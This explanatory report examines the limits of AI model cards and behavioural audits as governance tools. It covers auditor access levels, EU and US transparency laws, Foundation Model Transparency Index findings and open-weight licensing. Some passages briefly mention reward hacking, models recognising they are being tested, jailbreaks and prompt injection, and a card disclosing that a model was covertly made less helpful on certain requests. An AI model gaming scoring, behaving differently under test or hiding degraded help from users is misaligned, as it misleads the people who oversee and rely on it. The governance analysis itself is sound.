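# The limits of model cards and behavioural audits in governing AI systems, and the proposed alternatives

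## Model cards, behavioural audits and the jobs governance gives them

Much of the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on model cards and behavioural audits. A model card is a document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. In a behavioural audit, an assessor gives a system chosen questions or tasks and judges it by its outputs. Companies publish cards and run tests when they release a model, and legislators in Europe and the United States have written both practices into law.

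Model cards were introduced when a typical model did one thing, such as detecting faces or scoring comments. Cards and behavioural audits now have to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other organisations build their own products, and people disagree about how far governance can rely on them. Some critics want auditors to have deeper access to models and to the companies that make them. Others want regulators to map the supply chain behind an AI product, or to monitor the chips, data centres and cloud services on which models run.

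### From the two-page card to the system card

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in response to several embarrassing failures. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with others showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that errors of this kind came to light only after companies had deployed the systems and the people affected had complained. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to describe how a part performs under different test conditions.

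Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might affect how well the model works, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph, the camera, or the lighting. Above all, they wanted developers to break down their test results by these factors and by combinations of them, because an average can hide a failure. They illustrated this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not have discriminated against Black women, but overlooked that the women it hired were White and the Black people it hired were men.

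One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed many real smiles among men as a whole. A reader could conclude that the program might be good enough for picking out "fun moments" from an album but would work poorly where the absence of a smile mattered. The other example covers two versions of a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The early version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so the paper recommends updating the card with every release.

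Mitchell and colleagues recommended the model card as one tool among several, alongside third-party audits and adversarial testing. Their proposal allowed developers to keep proprietary training techniques private and give only basic details of the training data. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

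Cards then spread in two directions. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the card became the usual description accompanying an upload. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, lists aids for writing them, including a community guidebook on how to structure a card and a web application for creating one from scratch. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site passed one million models in late 2024 and 1.7 million by mid-2025, far beyond the scale of anything in the original proposal.

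The leading developers instead moved towards fewer and much longer documents. Meta formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole system, from data through model to product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. A chatbot likewise consists of a model, an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and often connections to other software. The term "system card" now refers to a long document on safety tests and safeguards that a leading developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 describes the model's capabilities and limits, the company's safety tests, and evaluations by two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1, from the same year, reports tests tied to the company's own safety policy and covers prompt injection, in which an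 attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

The names of these documents don't reliably indicate their contents. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose as system cards, and Meta's 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Mitchell and colleagues originally intended model cards mainly for people deciding whether a model suited their needs. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, now also publish test results to persuade governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release.

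### Tests of behaviour, and audits in the strict sense

Behavioural audits commonly take three forms. A bias audit compares a system's outputs or error rates across groups of people. The smile-detector analysis is a small example, and New York City requires such audits of automated hiring tools. A capability test scores a model on set tasks to find out what it can do. For foundation models, governments are most concerned about dangerous tasks, such as helping with a cyberattack. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make the system misbehave and collect the failures they find. A typical example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

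In the strict sense, an audit is a check against a stated standard by someone other than the audited party. This combines two published definitions. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and of communicating the result to those with a stake in it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of an audit as assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. People also use "audit" for work that doesn't meet the strict definition, such as testing by a company's own red team, which isn't independent, or by an outside researcher who tries out a chatbot and reports whatever seems odd, with no standard to check against. Both kinds of testing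 may still produce valuable evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which third parties must use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Little current practice meets this definition. According to the paper, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and when assessors do see private material, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

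Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander and colleagues distinguish governance audits, which examine the company that designs and distributes a model, from model audits, which examine the model before release, and application audits, which examine a product built on it. They recommend all three, with the findings of each informing the others. Behavioural methods suit model and application audits but are of little use in a governance audit, because questioning a model will not reveal whether its maker has a working procedure for handling incidents.

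### What an auditor can see

How much an audit can find depends on what the auditor has access to. A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input, and gradients measure how a small change in the weights or the input would alter the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. Casper and colleagues use these terms to distinguish the following kinds of access.

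| Kind of access | What the auditor has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, attacks by hand, automated attacks that work by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals too, such as the probabilities behind each choice of word | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | The full system, including weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to fine-tune | Stronger attacks using gradients, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
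| Outside-the-box | Information on how the developer built and runs the system: code, data, methods, internal test results | Scrutiny of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels of access to a model, each including what the one below it offers. Casper and colleagues place what they call "de facto white-box" access near the top. It lets an auditor run any analysis on the model through an interface without being able to copy the weights, which addresses developers' concern about theft.

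Outside-the-box access is information about the developer's work, so it is separate from that ladder and doesn't depend on how much access an auditor has to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, run and modify, has white-box access to it but may know nothing about its training data. An auditor might also read every internal test report and still only be able to type questions into the finished product. A model card is a limited form of outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues note, and is much less informative than full records of training and testing.

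*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also separates model access from model information. It treats time separately too, since evaluators may get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. For practical use, it defines three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels make it easier for companies and regulators to say what they are offering or asking for. They also make it easy to forget that these pairings are a convention, and that a developer could give extensive model access but little information, or the reverse.

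### Four jobs

People expect a governance instrument to do at least one of four jobs: inform people, verify claims, assign responsibility, or trigger action. The smile detector shows that an instrument can do one of these without doing the others. Suppose a company wants to build the detector into photo software. The company learns from the model card that the detector makes more mistakes with older men. To verify that claim, someone with no stake in the result would have to repeat the analysis, which is feasible here because the test photographs are public. Neither step settles whether the developer or the company that sold the software must fix the fault, or which of them answers to a customer it harms. Even if everyone agrees on the fault and who is responsible for it, nothing has to happen unless a rule attaches a consequence to the finding, such as removing a product from the market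 if its error rate exceeds a certain level.

Each job needs something the others do not supply. Informing people requires readers who can understand and use the document. Verifying a claim requires evidence that its author does not control. Assigning responsibility requires a rule about who owes what to whom, and action requires a threshold and someone with the power to enforce it. Early writing on cards and audits concentrated on information and verification. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model might use its card to "pursue remedies", but the remedies would have to come from elsewhere. Mökander and colleagues wrote that the division of responsibility between the makers of foundation models and the developers who build on them was unresolved, and they set aside the question of how to ensure that audits have consequences.

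### The two instruments in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed set of duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the text as consolidated at 27 July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for foundation models, to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results. Providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give separate information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limits. Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the training content, so the legal equivalent of a model card in Europe is largely confidential. Providers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence do not have to provide either the documentation for authorities or the information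 for companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale, with a significant effect on the EU market through a model's reach or its harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The Act therefore makes behavioural testing a legal duty of the provider.

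Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with their legal duties. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the provider has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, and when it cannot find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators are to have adequate access, which can include white-box access to activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The providers' duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began a year later, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code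 of Practice* (2025), so as of December 2026 they have been in force for four months.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on publication. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card or model card that contains this information counts as compliance. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by saying so. Both California and the EU use a threshold of training computation to help decide which models face the heavier duties.

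According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2030 to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed the requirement. The Act instead bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which also apply when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. In terms of the four jobs, SB 53 informs the public and makes developers answerable for what they publish, but it verifies little. It can trigger action where a framework promises action, so a developer that has committed to withholding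 a dangerous model risks a penalty for releasing it, although a vaguer framework reduces that risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and the legislature later replaced the original text. The version in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) follows California's law almost word for word, including the provision on system cards and model cards, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large frontier developers to register with the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

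Illinois has enacted a similar law. John Bailey defends the approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, evidently wants more than disclosure. On 10 November 2026 she launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists are to test advanced AI systems independently. She said in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) that the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word".

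## What model cards disclose and what they leave out

A developer writes its own model card and, apart from the items a law requires, decides what goes into it. The first argument against cards is that developers will therefore publish flattering or harmless facts and leave out damaging ones. Good test scores help to sell a model, whereas details of the training data may help a copyright holder to sue, details of the training method may help a competitor, and a frank account of the risks may help an injured customer in court. Outsiders can discover many of the harmless facts by using the model, but only the developer knows what went into it, so cards should be least informative about what readers can't find out elsewhere.

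A classic economic argument, known as unravelling, predicts the opposite. If buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing, the seller with the best product gains by disclosing, then so does the second best, until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers know less than sellers, points out that this process often stops partway. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their products hard to compare. Disclosure has worked in some trades, such as restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades have improved practices, but restaurants don't usually grade themselves. An AI developer chooses the tests for its own model card and reports the results.

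### What ordinary cards contain

*What's documented in AI?*, the analysis of about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, provides the earliest large body of evidence. The site held 74,970 models on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched for keywords that indicate each standard section and found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4%, on evaluation in 15.4% and on environmental impact in 2.0%. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, but only 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

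Few of the people uploading models to Hugging Face can have had valuable trade secrets, so lack of effort probably explains much of the gap in documentation. The site's own user study had found that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. Software had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with a control group of 92 similar models. Most uploaders hadn't written a card, even though one took little time and seemed to attract users. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Such warnings protect the developer without telling readers how the model fails.

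Smaller and more recent samples show a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found the model's architecture and test metrics in more than 90% of them. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Developers put usage information under 97 different headings, which made the cards hard to compare. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, meaning how developers obtained the material and labour behind their models. The cards covered licensing and the acknowledgement of sources fairly well but largely neglected six aspects, most of them social or labour-related.

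### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large companies have trade secrets and face lawsuits, so they are a better test of the argument. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much each company makes public about its flagship model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computation, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and effects. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data.

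The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The team compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public sources, with an AI agent searching in parallel. The other ten took no part. One said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and could contest them. Companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points. The score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19 points.

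This procedure corrected mistakes, but it also favoured companies that took part. Those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could publish new facts in the reports. Wan and colleagues tried to account for this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5, so participation doesn't explain the whole difference. The Index also credits information from any public source, so a company's score may overstate how much its model card contains.

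The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 and fell into three clusters:

- IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history.
- Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.
- Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with Midjourney and xAI lowest at 14 each.

The averages by topic matter more for the argument against cards. The table gives a selection.

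| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Data on how people use the model | 25% |
| Computation, including energy and water | 26% |
| Impact after release | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release, including terms and change logs | 69% |

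Companies were most open about rules and terms that customers need anyway and that help protect the company in a dispute. They were least open about training data, computation and what happens once people use the model. Ten of the 13 published none of the key information on environmental impact. Six did not meet the indicator for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used, so the public usually can't check whether a model exceeds the computation thresholds in Californian and EU law.

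The gap between capabilities and risks is larger in the underlying disclosures than it looks in the table. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three reported how well these worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores attract customers, while reports of risk may increase a company's legal liability.

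Even the capability results are hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions and answers may score well by reproducing them. Outsiders who can't inspect the training data have little way to tell whether a high score reflects memorization or ability. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their capability tests.

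### Why companies withhold information

Companies' stated reasons for withholding information closely match the argument. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), developers mentioned trade secrets in their models and legal exposure over data. Anthropic had good reason to worry about legal exposure, since it settled a single copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic withheld information for 27 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, warning that describing its data could help attackers poison it and that publishing figures on computation could help competitors and "bad actors" reverse-engineer its approach.

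Some of these reasons are sound, but they don't explain why companies in the same industry behave so differently. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, whereas Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Security needn't prevent all disclosure either, since eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

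Customers seem to influence that choice. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on risk when they build a model into a product and may want to know where its data came from, something consumers rarely ask. This supports a modified argument that a company's incentives depend on who is buying as well as on who might sue. Whether a company releases a model's weights is a poor predictor of how much else it discloses. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released weights and scored in the bottom half, while Writer scored 72 with a closed model.

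### Has disclosure declined?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These averages are weak evidence for the industry decline that Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports, because both the indicators and the companies scored changed that year. The team wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 others and kept only nine unchanged. It also made some harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Four companies entered the Index for the first time, all with low scores. The 2024 rise was also partly due to a change in method. The team asked companies to write their own reports for the first time, and the companies used them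 to publish new information.

Better evidence comes from facts that companies once published but later withheld. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (small units of text), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Some disclosure has certainly been lost, though probably less than a fall of 17 points suggests. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that their makers have since replaced, such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3.

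Scores also depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at around 80% in the same month that the Index gave it 14. Their scheme assigns 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks and only 5% to hardware, software and energy, and it uses three language models to judge web search results. They also looked at later documentation. The Index assessed Grok 3, for which Stanford HAI found no information on risks or mitigations, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) discusses malicious use and loss of control. The Index is more useful for readers who mainly want to know about training data, though those interested in whether a company reports jailbreak tests may prefer the other scheme.

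### Recent system cards compared

In spring 2025 developers were deciding for themselves when to publish safety documents and which models needed them, and several leading ones published late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although at a summit in Seoul the previous year it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing a week after the company had called it "forthcoming". When Google published one, Fortune reported that a governance expert had criticised it as meagre, and found Meta's card for Llama 4 similar in length and detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

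AI developers differed widely in how they reported dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared their reporting on chemical and biological risks. Anthropic described more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus and included results for humans and other AI systems for comparison. Google reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro in moderate detail, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

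By 2026 the leading developers were publishing far more. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and reports that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*. xAI had published little about earlier models, and Campsie and colleagues consider Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

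Comparing model cards by length alone is unfair to Google. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains that the company's cards only summarise its evaluation results, which appear in full in separate safety reports. Google has also expanded the cards, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) tells readers to expect more on training data and intended uses than in previous cards.

Longer documents haven't made models much easier to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave more space to the model's internal workings and to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Meta emphasised Llama 4's environmental footprint. Campsie and colleagues add that even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.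 Some developers now report signs that a model recognised it was being tested, which makes the results even harder to interpret.

### How far long cards answer the argument

Defenders of model cards can point to exceptions to the rule that developers leave out whatever might harm their interests. A clear one is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, the day they launched. Its first version disclosed that the company had deliberately made Claude less effective at helping people to build frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Customers might have struggled to discover this on their own. Within two days Anthropic had changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model instead, and had revised the card.

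The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a weaker example. Anthropic acknowledged greater uncertainty because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but the incidents were already public, and not mentioning them would have looked worse. Readers of any card also cannot tell how many other unflattering results the developer left out.

The argument holds up better for training data and methods. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, describes Anthropic's system card as lengthy, yet lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for openness with the public, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that they start by publishing how much computation each model used, which they already know. Developers now disclose much more about how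 their models behave in tests, but still withhold much of what an outsider would need to check or explain the results.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing cards from four developers, proposes judging a card by whether a reader can follow its reasoning, rather than by its length. The reasoning should lead from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to accept the company's judgement, which can happen even with a 300-page card.

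IBM's score shows that much fuller disclosure is feasible. It is the only company in the Index to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and it also gives outsiders such as auditors access to the data. But IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer. It estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, a small sum by frontier standards, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computation are also the most secretive about it. IBM's example therefore doesn't show that its competitors could disclose as much without losing by it.

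Regulators can change that calculation by requiring everyone to disclose the same things. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may report selectively, and recommends outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. California and the EU already require public summaries of training data, and Wan and colleagues expect the European rule to raise scores in future editions of the Index. Orr (2026) is less hopeful, arguing in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a summary of a dataset's contents still hides the practices, standards and reasoning a company used to assemble it.

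## Why an accurate model card may still change nothing

Suppose that a developer publishes a complete and truthful model card. The argument that this will make the developer accountable has four premises:

1. Somebody with a stake in the model reads the card.
2. That person can interpret the information and check it.
3. They have the power to act on it, perhaps by choosing another model, adding a safeguard or going to court.
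4. The developer feels the result and so has a reason to improve the model.

Accountability needs all four premises, but the first three are enough for safer use, because a customer who learns of a weakness can often work around it without the developer's help.

### Who reads the card

Open-weight models are a hard test for this argument because a developer can't control what people do with the weights after releasing them, and the card is often its main means of warning them. Sungwon Chae and four colleagues, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

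| What the model came with | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy is a list of uses that the developer forbids, such as deception or, in DeepSeek's case, military applications.

The figure for safety is probably too high. It seems to come from a keyword search covering 12 categories of risk. The two most common categories were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256 models), but the keywords for both include "capabilities", a word that any developer might use to praise its model. Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing any tests.

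Even an accurate card may never reach the people who need it. Suppose a company releases a chatbot with a thorough card. A hobbyist trains it further on medical questions and uploads the result under a new name, and a start-up builds an app on the hobbyist's version. The start-up sees the hobbyist's page, which may contain no safety information. If the hobbyist did copy the original card, its test results may not hold for the new model, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

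A model can also pick up another model's behaviour without anyone copying weights. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or have another model grade its answers, and the new model may pick up the older one's biases and refusal patterns. Developers rarely disclose this in a standard form. Chae and colleagues call it a "hidden heritage problem", because people who build on the new model can't tell where its behaviour came from. They suggest cryptographically signed cards and machine-readable records that follow a model through each modification, similar to the bills of materials that others propose for whole AI systems.

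### What readers can check

Authors and publishers have a strong reason to read what developers disclose about training data, because they can sue if a developer used their work unlawfully. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that such lawsuits can cost developers a lot of money. The European and Californian rules on training-data summaries are therefore a good test of whether readers can interpret and check what developers disclose.

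The summary of training data that the AI Act requires is meant to help people enforce their rights. On 24 July 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the Act, issued a six-page form for it. The form asks about the model, the sources of its data (including public datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data) and how the developer processed the data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search that it describes as exhaustive. The search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them took effect. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. Enforcement had not begun, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, so the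 search shows what companies did while they faced no penalty.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system they have offered to the public since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the legislature did not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism.

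Developers have used this freedom. OpenAI's summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. As Orr points out, it doesn't explicitly tell copyright holders whether the company used their work. Anthropic published an AI-generated disclosure. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that this disclosure plainly fails the spirit of the law, though the article is fairly sympathetic to the industry on copyright and considers some of the details the law demands unimportant. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

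More detailed summaries wouldn't necessarily give readers what they need. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between describing a dataset and giving people access to it. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs "membership access", the ability to submit a text and learn whether it is in the dataset. Current rules require only descriptions. She can't settle the matter by questioning the model either, because it may have memorised a passage without ever reproducing it. Questioning a model also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. Shen and colleagues expect that workers, data vendors or consumers who know such statements are false may have to push for them to be checked.

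Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, illustrate Orr's point that summaries hide how a company assembled its data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know the rules that determine which pages are collected first. Earlier research found that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Someone who objects to that imbalance needs to know the rules as well as the list of sites the crawler visited.

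### What readers can do

A model card can discourage a harmful use but can't forbid it. Developers write acceptable use policies to forbid such uses, but most popular open-weight models come with licences that place few limits on how people use them. In the sample Chae and colleagues studied, 61.4% of models had a permissive open-source licence, usually Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63 models).

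Permissive licences weaken use policies. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work, without requiring them to accept any terms first. Its full list of conditions for redistribution doesn't include bans that the developer publishes elsewhere. The developer can't add such a ban and keep a recognised open-source licence, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves these licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate between fields of use. A separate policy might still bind users as a contract, but only if they agreed to it, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

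Alibaba, whose Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, has a usage policy that restricts high-risk uses. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention this policy, so a person could download a Qwen model without learning of it. Even if they did learn of it, the licence, which is Apache 2.0 for most of the models, might well override it.

Meta does better by making the policy for its Llama models part of the licence, so a user who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model. But software licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights. Developers also have few practical ways to find out how people use a model on their own computers.

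Chae and colleagues propose a remedy with three layers:

- **Information.** A "safety card" would name the models that influenced the new one, including any that only generated training data or graded answers. It would also describe how the developer trained in the safeguards, how they held up against role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and how much effort it takes to remove them. Anyone who modified the model would have to update or replace the card.
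- **Rules.** Developers would adopt standard acceptable use policies, so that prohibited uses no longer differed so much from one company to the next.
- **Law.** A revised Apache licence would include the use policy. It would also put the model card in the place of the copyright notice, which people must keep when they redistribute the work.

The licence is the most useful addition, because it deals with both the conflict over permitted uses and the loss of information along the way. It wouldn't help anyone detect violations, so the proposal relies for that on platforms such as Hugging Face, which could make people acknowledge the safety information before a download, take reports of misuse and remove offending models. Platforms can't control copies that people already have.

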